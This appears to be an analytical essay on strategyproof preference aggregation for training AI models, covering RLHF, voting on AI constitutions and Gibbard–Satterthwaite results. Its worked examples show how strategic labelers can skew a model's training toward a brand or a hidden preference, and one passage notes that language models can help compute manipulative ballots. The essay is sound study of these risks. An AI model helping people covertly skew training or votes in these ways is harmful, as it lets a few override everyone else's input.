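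Two existing training methods are not strategyproof. One, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates everyone's weights and maximises a cautious estimate of the total reward. Suppose labeler 1 cares only about detail and labeler 2 only about warnings. Answer a has ½ unit of each, and answer b has ¾ of a unit of detail and no warnings. If both labelers report honestly, the total reward is 1 for a and ¾ for b, so the method picks a. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike warnings as much as they like detail, the apparent total for a falls to ½ and the method picks b. Labeler 1's real reward rises from ½ to ¾, while labeler 2's falls from ½ to 0.

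A labeler can do far more damage by using a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose there are eleven labelers. Ten care only about accuracy, and each gives it a weight of 1. The eleventh wants answers to promote a certain brand and gives that a weight of 1. None of them cares whether the tone is formal. The two possible answers are as follows.

| | Accuracy | Promotion | Formality | Real total reward | Apparent total after the lie |
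|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Answer b | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 9.95 |

The eleventh labeler almost always clicks on the more formal answer, falsely signalling that they care only about formality, with a weight of 10. The method then picks b. The liar gains 0.1, and the other ten labelers lose 9.9 in total. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a case like this to show that one strategic labeler can destroy almost all of the available reward.

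The example is extreme because the ten honest labelers care much less than the scale allows. A developer could prevent the formality trick by rescaling each labeler's weights to the same length (the square root of the sum of their squares). Labeler 1's lie about warnings would still work, though, with b beating a by about 0.53 to 0.50.

### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that strategyproof training can give very poor results, by turning elections into training problems. They represent any election with k voters as a single question, with voters as labelers and one possible answer for each candidate. Each answer has its own feature, so a labeler's weights can express any ranking of the answers. The proof gives a labeler's favourite a weight of 1, their second choice slightly less than 1, and all the others close to 0. Any training method then works as a voting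 rule. If the method is strategyproof and settles on one answer, the voting rule is also strategyproof, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it either has a dictator or can only ever pick from two answers.

Both kinds of rule can do badly. Suppose there are k labelers, and the dictator ranks answer x first and y second, while everyone else ranks y first and x last. The dictator gets x, for an average reward of 1/k, when y would have given nearly 1. If the rule can only pick from two answers and there are at least four, everyone's two favourites may be among the answers it can't pick, and the average reward is then close to 0. In the worst case, a strategyproof method therefore loses at least (k − 1)/k (0.9 for ten labelers) and achieves at most 1/k of the best possible reward. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this loss, which remains even when the developer can estimate everyone's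 weights perfectly.

Language models usually pick their answers partly at random, so it matters whether the result also covers randomised policies. The paper extends the result to these policies by citing Gibbard's 1978 theorem as showing that every strategyproof lottery rule is a mixture of dictatorships and two-option rules. But the theorem also allows other unilateral rules, which depend on only one person's ranking but don't always choose that person's favourite. For example, a developer could draw one labeler at random and toss a coin between that labeler's two favourite answers. Nobody can gain by lying about their top two. In the proof's example, each labeler has a different favourite, but all share a second choice that they like almost as much. This rule picks the shared answer at least half the time, so the average reward is at least about ½, however many labelers there are.

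For methods that use only rankings, a larger example fixes the proof. Each labeler has 99 private favourites ranked above the shared answer, each worth nearly 1 to that labeler and almost nothing to anyone else. When probabilities are averaged over every way of assigning the answers to these roles, a strategyproof unilateral rule can't give a labeler's 100th choice a higher probability than any of the 99 above it. The shared answer therefore gets an average probability of at most 1%, and the average reward falls back towards 1/k.

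The repair secures the bound for methods that settle on one answer, but not for all randomised methods that also use the strength of people's preferences. The proof assigns one set of weights to each ranking, whereas Gibbard's theorem on ranked ballots requires that people can't gain by lying under any set of weights that fits their ranking. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that nobody has yet described all the strategyproof rules for people who compare lotteries by expected utility.

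Random dictatorship picks one of the k labelers at random and uses their favourite answer. If rewards are never negative, each labeler can therefore expect at least 1/k of the highest reward they could get.

### A median of estimated weights

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It finds the weights that best explain each labeler's clicks and gives each estimate a margin of error. It then takes the median of the labelers' weights for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, many medians are possible, and the method picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them.

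The restriction is that the developer can adjust each feature independently over a fixed range. This rules out the examples in the impossibility proof, where giving one answer more often means giving another less often. If the developer knew the weights exactly, the best policy would push each feature to the top of its range when the median weight is positive and to the bottom when it is negative. Each feature would in effect be decided by majority vote, and honesty would be a dominant strategy. The formality trick fails here because one labeler with a weight of 10 can't move the median of ten zeros.

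In practice, the features of an answer often depend on each other. Adding warnings makes an answer longer, so someone who likes warnings but hates long answers has the same difficulty as a voter whose preferences aren't separable.

The method is only approximately strategyproof because the developer estimates the weights from noisy clicks. An error can give a median the wrong sign, which a labeler may be able to exploit. With high probability, the labeler's gain is at most proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring a logarithmic term. κ is smaller when the labeler's comparisons cover the range of possible policies better. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per person would halve this limit.

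The bound on lost reward has two parts. The first is proportional to √(d/k), where k is the number of labelers, so it shrinks as more labelers take part. The second is proportional to k√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. With ten times as many labelers, each must make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

The first part also relies on the questionable claim that the median of many people's weights approaches the mean. This is true if the weights are spread evenly on both sides of the mean, but not in general. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2. The median is 1 and the mean is −0.2, however many labelers there are. If the feature can range from −1 to 1, the method sets it to 1, for an average reward of −0.2, when setting it to −1 would have given +0.2. The median prevents exaggeration because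 it doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, so a minority that really does have more at stake gets no extra influence.

### Summarising a model by its impact

Wojtowicz and colleagues leave aside the estimation of preferences and ask how to combine them once people have reported them. Their model answers a stream of queries, each with two possible answers. For each query, let α be the list of differences between the features of the two answers. A model with weights θ gives the first answer with probability σ(α·θ), where the dot means multiplying feature by feature and adding up. The model's *impact* is

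ψ(θ) = the average over all queries of α × (σ(α·θ) − ½)

A model's impact is the amount by which it shifts each feature compared with choosing between answers by coin toss. Suppose there is only one query, with two possible answers. The first has one more unit of detail and one fewer warning than the second, and the model gives it 80% of the time. The impact is 0.3 for detail and −0.3 for warnings. A person who values detail at 2 and warnings at 1 gains 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, and a person with the opposite values loses 0.3.

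Impact is enough to calculate each person's welfare. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat faces, and each point in it corresponds to one model, ignoring differences in θ that affect no query. Finding the best model is then a linear optimisation problem.

This also gives a large family of strategyproof rules, which the paper calls voting by issues. On each query, everyone votes for one of the two answers, and extra votes for an answer never make the model less likely to give it. Each person's welfare is a sum over queries, so nobody gains by voting dishonestly, for the same reason as when people with separable preferences vote on each principle separately. Nobody can exaggerate, because a vote records only which answer someone prefers, not how strongly. The family includes majority rule and a rule that gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the vote. The second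 rule gives everyone the same expected welfare as random dictatorship.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a developer can use one fixed model, without holding a draw, to give everyone the same expected welfare as random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. This removes one objection to random dictatorship, that a single person's favourite might become the rule for everybody. If there is only one query and 70 out of 100 people want a full answer to it, the model gives one 70% of the time. This is an odd compromise for a question about medicines, since two patients who ask the same thing may get different answers.

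Random dictatorship can also lose a lot of welfare. Suppose nine people each gain 1 if the model gives the first answer instead of the second, and a tenth loses 10. The best model always gives the second answer, which is worth 0.5 more in total than tossing a coin. The random-dictatorship model gives the first answer 90% of the time, which is worth 0.4 less than the coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the share of welfare lost has no useful upper limit, whatever chances the designer gives each person. This is worse than the 1/k above because welfare here can be negative.

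They then calculated the loss for preferences fitted to people's real choices in four datasets. Community Alignment contains comparisons of chatbot answers, and they used 2,387 of its annotators, each with at least 20 responses. The other three datasets contain choices about who should receive a kidney, which organisations should receive donated food, and whom a vehicle should spare in a crash (Moral Machine). The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query.

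| Dataset | Features | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donation | 7 | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is smaller where people agree more. In Community Alignment, where the average query splits people about 80 to 20, random dictatorship keeps nearly three-quarters of the best possible welfare. But it leaves some annotators worse off than a coin toss would, as do ordinary RLHF and the model with the highest total welfare. The designer can guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare, but this lowers the average. The guarantee also gives extra weight to the people it protects, so they have a reason to exaggerate the harm they would suffer.

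These figures measure how much welfare the rule would lose if everyone were honest, and they are only as accurate as the fitted preferences. The fit for Moral Machine is poor. It predicted 60% of the choices held back for testing, and its log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from giving each option a 50% chance. The fit for Community Alignment was better, predicting 74.5% of the choices. In all four datasets, the method treats people who choose consistently as if they cared more, so the welfare totals may partly reflect who was paying attention.

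Community Alignment's annotators made about 57 comparisons each. With 15 features, k√(d/n) exceeds 1,200 before any constants, so the median method's guarantee is uninformative for a dataset like this one. The method might still work well in practice.

### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof, which seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues. If training and deployment use the same mix of queries, the trained model gives everyone the same expected welfare as a model that randomly picks a labeler for each query and copies their choice. If labelers always click on the answer they prefer, this is a form of voting by issues, so honest clicking is best.

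The disagreement arises partly because the models let labelers change different things. In the strategyproof case, a labeler can change only which answer they click on. Kleine Buening and colleagues also let labelers change the probability of each click, and so how strong their preferences appear. When Wojtowicz and colleagues allow this too, they agree that RLHF rewards misreporting. A labeler always gains by clicking more consistently than their real preferences would produce, and could always gain more by being more consistent still. This misreporting is fairly harmless, since the labeler never has to favour the answer they like less. If everyone did it, the result would approach voting by issues.

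How the developer uses the clicks matters at least as much. Pessimistic Social Welfare adds up the estimated weights and picks the answer with the highest total, so a labeler who claims a weight of 10 counts ten times as much as one who claims 1. A model that reproduces the frequency of clicks gives each labeler only their own share of influence. Under that model, the eleventh labeler in the formality example, who really does prefer answer b, would get it one time in eleven.

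Likewise, in the colour example, false clicks for green over red help the blue supporters if the model always gives the top-scoring answer, but if it reproduces the frequency of clicks, they only make it choose green over red more often. According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, a model trained with RLHF ends up somewhere between its original behaviour and always giving the top-scoring answer, because training usually penalises it for changing too much. How much labelers can gain by lying may therefore depend on how strongly the developer optimises for high scores.

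Both papers assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, but Gibbard's theorem is decisive in only one of them because they define outcomes differently. The impossibility proof only needs people to be able to rank the answers to one question in any order, and weighted sums allow this if every answer has its own feature. For Wojtowicz and colleagues, an outcome is the model's behaviour on all queries together, and weighted sums can't express every ranking of those outcomes. For example, they can't represent someone who wants a full answer to one query only if the model refuses another. Preferences are therefore separable across queries, and each query has only two answers, so majority voting on each is strategyproof without a dictator. But a real model can answer the same query in countless ways, and once people choose among three or more answers, Gibbard's theorem applies again within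 a single query.

### Demonstrations and payments

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that watches several people act, works out what they want, and then tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. If people care mostly about what the robot will do later, Gibbard's theorem implies that some of them will do best by acting in ways that misrepresent what they want. A second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that for a common type of learning method, a person can quickly compute the most effective way to mislead the robot, so the difficulty of the calculation does not protect the method from manipulation.

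The same paper suggests discouraging dishonesty by letting demonstrations have real consequences. If people care enough about the direct result of their own actions, honesty is best under any rule. With three people, three options and plurality voting, the share of preferences that give someone a reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth when people care as much about their own demonstration as about the robot's action. An RLHF developer could imitate this by asking labelers to compare answers to questions they really have, and showing them in full only the answer they choose. Someone who needs to know a dose would then hesitate to choose a useless reply. Labelers who want to change what other people see would be harder to deter.

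Payments can have a similar effect. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups that share a fine-tuned model, such as hospitals with different specialisms. Without payments, a group can almost always gain by understating how much it values the answers it likes least. They propose an extension of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment from auction theory, which charges each group for the loss it causes the others. In the example with detail and warnings, labeler 1's lie lowers labeler 2's reward by ½, so labeler 1 would have to pay ½ for a gain of ¼.

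Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule out this use of payments, because the outcome now includes money and the model assumes that everyone values money in the same simple way. That assumption may be reasonable for hospitals buying a service. In a public vote, payments would let rich people buy influence more easily than poor people. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider payments often impractical.

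A developer can also pay labelers instead of charging them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer-prediction methods, which use payments to encourage honest opinions when nobody can check the right answer. But payment can also give labelers a reason to lie. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies workers who misreport for money or for more influence over later rounds.

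### An honest public under an all-powerful owner

One recent result looks like a direct exception to Gibbard's theorem. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models a company and its users as two players, the Owner and the Public. The Owner selects some of an AI model's outputs and trains the next version on them. The Public then decides which of the new outputs to share and keep, and these join the pool of data for later rounds. In this game, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for both players in the long run, even though the AI model has many possible outputs.

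Gibbard's theorem still holds here because the Owner is a dictator. If the two players share any favourite outputs, the model produces only those. If they share none, it produces whichever of the Owner's favourites the Public likes best. In both cases the Owner gets a favourite, and could secure any other output by claiming to like it best. The Public only breaks ties among the Owner's favourites, so it has no reason to lie.

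The Owner has this power because the game assumes that each new model copies the Owner's selection exactly. The game also treats the public as one person, whereas real users would first have to agree on which of the Owner's favourites they prefer. With three or more to choose from, Gibbard's theorem would apply to their choice. A company that offers the public a shortlist of acceptable constitutions puts voters in the same position.

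### When people vote on a text instead

When people vote on a constitution, their ballots shape a text, which is then used to train the model. If people may rank the possible behaviours in any order, this extra step doesn't avoid the loss that Kleine Buening and colleagues prove, because their theorem applies to any method of turning preferences into a single behaviour.

Voting on a written constitution changes how people can cheat. With yes-or-no ballots, nobody can appear to care more by clicking consistently, and a principle about formal tone needs many supporters to pass. If the organiser adds up scores instead, exaggerating helps again. A text is also easier to inspect than a reward model. Other voters would notice a proposal that every answer should be formal and could ask who wants it and why, whereas a large weight on formality might stay hidden among thousands of clicks.

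A ballot may resist strategic voting better than comparisons do. The median method is only approximately strategyproof because the developer has to estimate people's weights from their clicks. If people instead state directly whether they want more or less of each feature, the method becomes exactly strategyproof, as long as the developer can adjust each feature independently.

The argument for voting by issues also applies if each principle governs its own set of questions. Rules about medicines and rules about political leaflets might meet this condition, but rules about giving exact doses and rules about asking for the patient's weight don't, because both affect the answer to the same question.

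Written constitutions are less suited to compromise by lottery than models trained on clicks. Such a model can give full answers 70% of the time without anyone having planned it, but few people would write "refuse three times out of ten" into a constitution. A constitution will more often follow the majority, leaving the minority with nothing on that point.

Besides using a constitution, many developers train on human comparisons of model responses. People who lost a vote on medical advice could sign up as labelers and choose responses that contradict the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic agents once they understand how the developer combines their answers. A strategyproof ballot would not prevent this, so a developer that wants to respect a public vote also has to check whether later feedback is undoing it.

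## Calculations and simulations of how often a false ballot pays

The preferences of the seven voters in the medical example were chosen so that someone would benefit from a false ballot. To see how unusual this is, we can give seven voters random preferences instead, with each voter equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of A, B and C. They vote by plurality, and ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. If everyone votes honestly, at least one voter could get a result they prefer by changing only their own ballot in about 26% of cases, and any given voter could do so in about 5.5%.

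Researchers call this assumption impartial culture. It lets them compare voting rules on equal terms, although any real public has more opinions in common than it assumes.

### Limits that hold for every rule

Nobody would need to worry about a rule that rewarded a false ballot in one case out of a trillion. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, asked whether one could exist. They measure how far a rule is from the theorem's two exceptions. Let ε be the share of ballot combinations on which someone would have to alter the result to turn the rule into a dictatorship, or into a rule with only two outcomes, whichever takes fewer alterations. Let Mᵢ be the chance that voter i gains when everyone's preferences are random and voter i submits another random ranking in place of the true one. With three options,

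M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ ≥ C × ε⁶

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule or on n, the number of voters. So if we pick a voter at random and change their ballot at random, the change pays with a probability of at least Cε⁶/n. If the rule treats all options alike, ε² replaces ε⁶, with a different constant.

The proof is similar in structure to Gibbard's. If false ballots rarely help the voters who cast them, the choice between two options can depend only slightly on where people rank the third. The proof then uses the rule to build a social ranking, pair by pair, that rarely contains a cycle. Approximate versions of Arrow's theorem show that any such ranking method is close to a dictatorship or nearly always puts one particular option at the top or bottom, which means that the original rule was close to one of the two exceptions.

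Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to q options, where q is at least four, for rules that treat the options alike. They showed that somebody can gain from a false ballot with a probability of at least

ε² / (10⁴ n³ q³⁰)

Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the requirement to treat options alike, at the price of a much smaller bound. For k options it is

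ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶)

The more general version suits AI constitutions better, because a developer will usually exclude some results in advance, such as any text that breaks the law. But neither bound is useful for estimating frequencies. With 1,000 voters and four options, the first is at most about 1 in 10³¹ and the second about 1 in 10³⁴⁰. Under plurality with three options and 1,000 random voters, somebody can gain from a false ballot in just under 5% of cases. Mossel and Rácz didn't try to make their bound tight. They wanted to show that the probability can't shrink exponentially as voters or options are added, which matters mainly for how hard a false ballot is to find.

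All these limits also depend on preferences being random. Friedgut and colleagues point out that no such limit can hold for every pattern of opinion, since people's preferences might always fall in combinations where nobody can gain from a false ballot. For example, the probability that someone can gain is zero if everyone has single-peaked preferences and the organiser uses the median rule.

### One voter among thousands

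Under plurality, a single ballot matters only when two options are tied or one vote apart. With n voters choosing at random, the gap between two options typically grows in proportion to √n, so the chance of a near-tie falls in proportion to 1/√n. It falls much faster when one option has a real lead. In the last two rows of this table, the voter likes the third-placed option best and the leading option least.

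| Electorate | Chance that a false ballot pays for a given voter |
|---|---|
| 7 voters with random preferences | 5.5% |
| 1,000 voters with random preferences | 0.8% |
| 1,000 voters, each with a 40%, 35% or 25% chance of favouring the three options | 0.3% |
| 10,000 voters with the same chances | about 1 in 4 billion |

The economists Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish call a rule *strategyproof in the large* if the most anyone can expect to gain by misreporting shrinks towards zero as more people take part. Their definition treats the other people's reports as independent draws from a distribution in which every report is possible. Plurality meets this definition because one voter's chance of affecting the result shrinks towards zero. This doesn't contradict the quantitative theorems, whose lower bounds also shrink as the number of voters grows.

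The figure of 1 in 4 billion depends heavily on the assumption that voters decide independently. Real voters read the same news and change their minds together, so even a very large vote can be much closer than expected. Suppose the gap between the two leading options among 10,000 voters is equally likely to be anything from 10 percentage points one way to 10 percentage points the other. There are then about 2,000 possible margins, and a false ballot helps the voter who casts it at one of them, so the chance is about 1 in 2,000.

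### Organised blocs

A group that votes together is much more likely to change the result than a single voter. Earlier work had shown that, for nearly all common rules and independent votes, a bloc much smaller than √n, where n is the number of voters, almost never changes the result, while one much larger than √n can almost always elect whatever it likes. In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) studied blocs of c√n voters for a fixed c, and proved that the probability of having some power and the probability of having complete power both rise smoothly as c grows. In the simulations in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), a bloc of about √n voters could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time.

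√n is about 32 for 1,000 voters, or 3.2% of the electorate, and 1,000 for a million voters, or 0.1%. A campaign therefore has to organise a smaller share of the electorate as the vote gets bigger, even though a lone voter becomes less likely to change the result.

But Mossel and colleagues assume that every option keeps a real chance of winning no matter how many people vote, which rules out a steady lead. In the example with 10,000 voters and a 5-point lead, about 500 supporters of the third option would have to switch to the second, far more than √10,000 = 100. Blocs are most dangerous on principles that divide the public evenly. A campaign also has to persuade its members to vote against their preferences, and some may refuse.

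These calculations hold everyone else's ballots fixed, but opponents can respond. Menton and Singh (2011), in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, retell a case from the Roman senate around the year 105. The senators were split almost evenly between acquitting, banishing and executing the accused. Pliny the Younger led the slightly larger group that favoured acquittal. The senate usually voted first on guilt and then on punishment. Pliny would have lost the first vote, so he persuaded the senate to hold a single three-way vote instead. The senators who wanted execution foresaw that acquittal would win and voted for banishment, so Pliny still lost.

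### The price of a lie in honest votes

A voting rule's weakness can be measured by how much a false ballot can achieve, as well as by how often one helps the voter. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) compare lying with recruiting like-minded voters. They ask how many extra copies of their honest ballot a voter would need, in the worst case, to guarantee a result at least as good as the best lie would bring.

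In a version of their example, 101 people rank four texts.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 (the possible liar) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1 | 4, 1, 2, 3 |
| 25 | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| 25 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| 49 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

Under instant-runoff voting, text 1 drops out, then text 3, and text 4 wins. If the first voter falsely puts text 3 on top, text 2 drops out instead of text 3. Text 2's votes then go to text 3, which beats text 4 by 51 votes to 50. The same false ballot also works under the Borda count, where text 4 otherwise leads text 3 by only 225 points to 224.

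Suppose the voter stays honest and brings friends with the same opinions. Under the Borda count, two friends are enough to make text 3 win. Under instant-runoff voting, text 4 still wins if the voter brings 23 friends. The voter can be sure of a better result only with 100 friends, who would give text 1 an outright majority.

This difference holds in general. With m options and n voters, a lie is worth m − 2 honest votes under the Borda count, about n/2 under plurality and n − 1 under instant-runoff voting. For four options and 1,000 voters, that is 2, 500 and 999. Berker and colleagues also prove a new version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. No rule that treats voters alike and lets every option win can keep this number below m − 2 for electorates of every size. In this sense, the Borda count is the best possible rule.

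For a constitution, the incentive to vote falsely depends on what goes on the ballot. If 1,000 people rank four versions of one principle, the Borda count gives them little reason to lie, since finding two like-minded voters would work as well. If they rank all 1,024 texts that ten principles can produce, the number of like-minded voters needed under the Borda count rises to 1,022, and plurality gives less reason to lie. Needing only a few extra voters doesn't protect the vote from someone who can open several accounts, because they can add those votes themselves.

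The price describes the worst case and does not measure how often it arises. Other measures rank the rules differently. *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform* (Laiho, 2026) reviewed the measures that economists use and found no consensus on which rules are most open to manipulation, because each measure rests on its own assumptions. An organiser who wants to justify a counting rule by its resistance to manipulation should therefore be able to say which kind of manipulation it prevents and why that kind matters.

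### Whether a strategic ballot is hard to work out

A voter who could gain from a false ballot still has to find one that works, which can be hard. In 1989, according to Friedgut and colleagues, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested using this difficulty as a defence against strategic voting. They constructed a voting rule under which finding a false ballot that helps the voter is NP-hard. A method that found one quickly in every case could also be used to quickly solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved the same for the single transferable vote, whose one-winner version is instant-runoff voting.

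NP-hardness leaves a serious gap as a defence against manipulation, because it concerns only the hardest cases. With three options a voter can try all six rankings, and with five there are only 120. With ten there are more than 3.6 million, but even then a random guess may work. Isaksson and colleagues showed that shuffling four neighbouring options on a random voter's ballot gives that voter a better result with a probability of at least ε²/(10⁹n⁴q³⁴). That is tiny, but it falls only as a power of n and q, and computer scientists usually count such problems as tractable. Friedgut and colleagues thought the defence might still hold, because real votes aren't random and because most voters might find manipulation hard even if a few find it easy. Menton and Singh note that under several of the rules that make manipulation hard, the organiser may also find it hard to work out the winner.

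AI weakens the defence further. A voter with no mathematical training can ask a language model to write and run a program that tries all 120 rankings. The program still needs the other voters' ballots, or a good guess at them, so getting that information is now the main obstacle to strategic voting in small votes.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Wesley Holliday, Alexander Kristoffersen and Eric Pacuit of how much information a machine needs to vote strategically. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to vote strategically under eight voting methods and six levels of information, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Networks with limited information found the Borda count comparatively easy to manipulate and instant-runoff voting comparatively hard, even though a voter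 who knows every ballot can exploit instant-runoff voting well. This reverses the order that Berker and colleagues found. A false ballot under instant-runoff voting can be worth a thousand honest ones, but the voter has to know almost exactly how everyone else will vote. A false ballot under the Borda count achieves less but is easier to get right. If many voters will ask an AI system for advice, how easy a false ballot is to get right may well matter more to an organiser choosing a rule than how much it can achieve.

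Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether language models vote strategically themselves. It has 600 elections with five voters and three to five options, under five voting rules. In exactly half of them, a false ballot gets the voter a better result than an honest one. The model receives a ranking to treat as its own and all the other ballots. A program then compares its vote with every vote it could have cast. Four different prompts ask the model, respectively, to vote according to its true preferences, to get the best winner it can, to remember that honest voting matters, and to act as an expert in voting theory.

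The paper reports only baselines, with no scores for language models. Where a false ballot could improve the result, a random valid ballot did so 22% of the time overall, 30% under instant-runoff voting and 13% under the Borda count. These figures come from very small elections with full information, so they don't conflict with the neural-network results. Any model able to run a program should beat these baselines easily. The more interesting test is whether the reminder about honesty stops a model from casting a beneficial false ballot that it is able to find.

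A campaign could also get the missing information from a language model, by giving it descriptions of thousands of voters and asking how each would vote. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which agents built on language models predicted people's policy choices better than those people's political orientation did. That is far from predicting an exact tie, but a bloc needs only a rough idea of which options are close.

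### Bad faith in a simulated constitution

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a national AI model whose constitution citizens and developers keep revising, with Denmark as the example. They simulated the whole constitution-writing process. In the simulation, 1,000 citizens propose provisions and dispute existing ones, and a committee of 50 decides. Half the committee are developers, who never act in bad faith, and the other half are citizens chosen by lottery once, at the start.

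Every provision is either harmful or harmless, though this is hidden. In each of 100 rounds, 2% of citizens propose a provision. An honest citizen's proposal is harmful 5% of the time. Bad citizens either attempt *capture*, making proposals that are harmful 90% of the time, or attempt *dilution*, proposing mostly harmless provisions but claiming that every provision they review is disputed, to clog the process. Honest committee members recognise harm 85% of the time, and bad members vote the wrong way 95% of the time. A provision passes with 25 votes. The committee can handle only 20 items per round, and the rest wait in a queue.

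A run succeeds if at least 90% of the provisions in the final text are harmless. Beltoft and colleagues looked for the largest share of bad citizens at which at least 95% of runs succeed.

| Strategy of the bad citizens | Largest tolerable share |
|---|---|
| Capture | 55% |
| Half capture, half dilution | 65% |
| Dilution | 80% |

The paper's main result is that the process withstands 50% bad citizens if 75% of the committee acts in good faith. The 75% figure follows from the 50% figure. If half the citizens are bad, they fill about half of the 25 citizen seats, and the 25 honest developers bring the honest share of the committee to 75%.

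The random draw of the committee matters a lot near the limit. When 60% of citizens are bad and attempt capture, the typical run ends with a text that is 98% harmless, but 27% of runs fail. A committee drawn from these citizens has 15 bad members on average and, given the voting probabilities, should pass about 2% of harmful proposals. A committee with 18 bad members should pass about 12%, and it sits for the whole run. Redrawing the committee regularly would spread this risk.

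Most of the protection comes from the developers' seats. When at least 75% of citizens were bad and used a mix of strategies, the median text was entirely harmful if developers held a quarter of the seats, 58% harmless if they held half, and entirely harmless if they held three-quarters. But developers with three-quarters of the seats can outvote the citizens on everything, so the process is safe only because the simulation assumes that the developers are safe.

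Bad faith in the simulation mostly isn't strategic voting in Gibbard's sense. A bad committee member who wants harmful provisions and votes to admit them is voting sincerely. Each provision either passes or fails, so voting for what one wants is a dominant strategy. Dilution is closer to strategic voting, because it involves claiming disagreements that don't exist. But the bad citizens do this with fixed probabilities, whether or not it helps them, and they never coordinate. No honest citizen exaggerates an objection to win a compromise. The simulation also assumes each provision has a right answer, whereas Gibbard's theorem concerns people who want different things.

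The simulation therefore tests whether a process survives a large number of hostile participants, but not whether ordinary participants would have reason to misreport. Testing that would require agents that have preferences over whole texts and can choose whichever action they expect to serve those preferences best. Organised attackers with that freedom might also succeed at well below 55%, for instance by filing false disputes only when the queue held harmless proposals that they wanted to delay. The queue is already a weak point, since even with no bad citizens, 465 items were still waiting at the end of an average run.

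### AI agents that vote on their own rules

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let groups of six AI agents write the rules they had to follow. All the agents ran on the same language model. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, which the group decided on by majority vote. Other groups had either a fixed constitution, developed beforehand by an automated search, or no constitution. The study covered 180 runs across three settings: a grid where agents gather resources, a trading market and a public goods game.

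In the public goods game, each agent decides how many of its ten tokens to put into a shared pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. The group gains when everyone contributes, but each agent gets back only a quarter of each token it puts in. Agents can also pay to punish one another. The searched constitution required agents to contribute everything and to punish anyone who didn't. It scored 0.472 on a scale that combines productivity, survival and lack of harm, while the agents' own rules scored 0.376. But when the multiplier fell to 0.75, contributing made the group worse off. The searched constitution was fixed, so it still required full contributions and scored 0.477, while agents who could see the new multiplier and write their own rules scored 0.536.

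In thirty runs, the voting agents never proposed that members should pay to punish each other. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to impose sanctions on its own members, but one of the agents' rules set a 5% penalty for low contributions. A simpler explanation for the lack of paid punishment is that the game eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, so an agent that paid to punish someone brought itself closer to elimination.

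These results don't show that the agents voted strategically. An agent that votes against a punishment rule because it fears the rule would leave it worse off is voting sincerely, and the study didn't compare the agents' votes with a separate record of their preferences. The study does suggest that voters who live under their own rules may leave out a rule that would benefit all of them, even if they all vote sincerely.

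### AI delegates

AI agents can also vote on people's behalf. Habermolt, a public platform described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), lets an agent interview its user, remember the answers and join discussions while the user is away. The agent writes an opinion, may add a statement for the group to adopt, and ranks all the statements. The platform counts the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs and always chooses one that beats all the others, if there is one. By the measure of Berker and colleagues, one false ballot under any rule with this property can be worth a number of honest ballots equal to at least about half the electorate.

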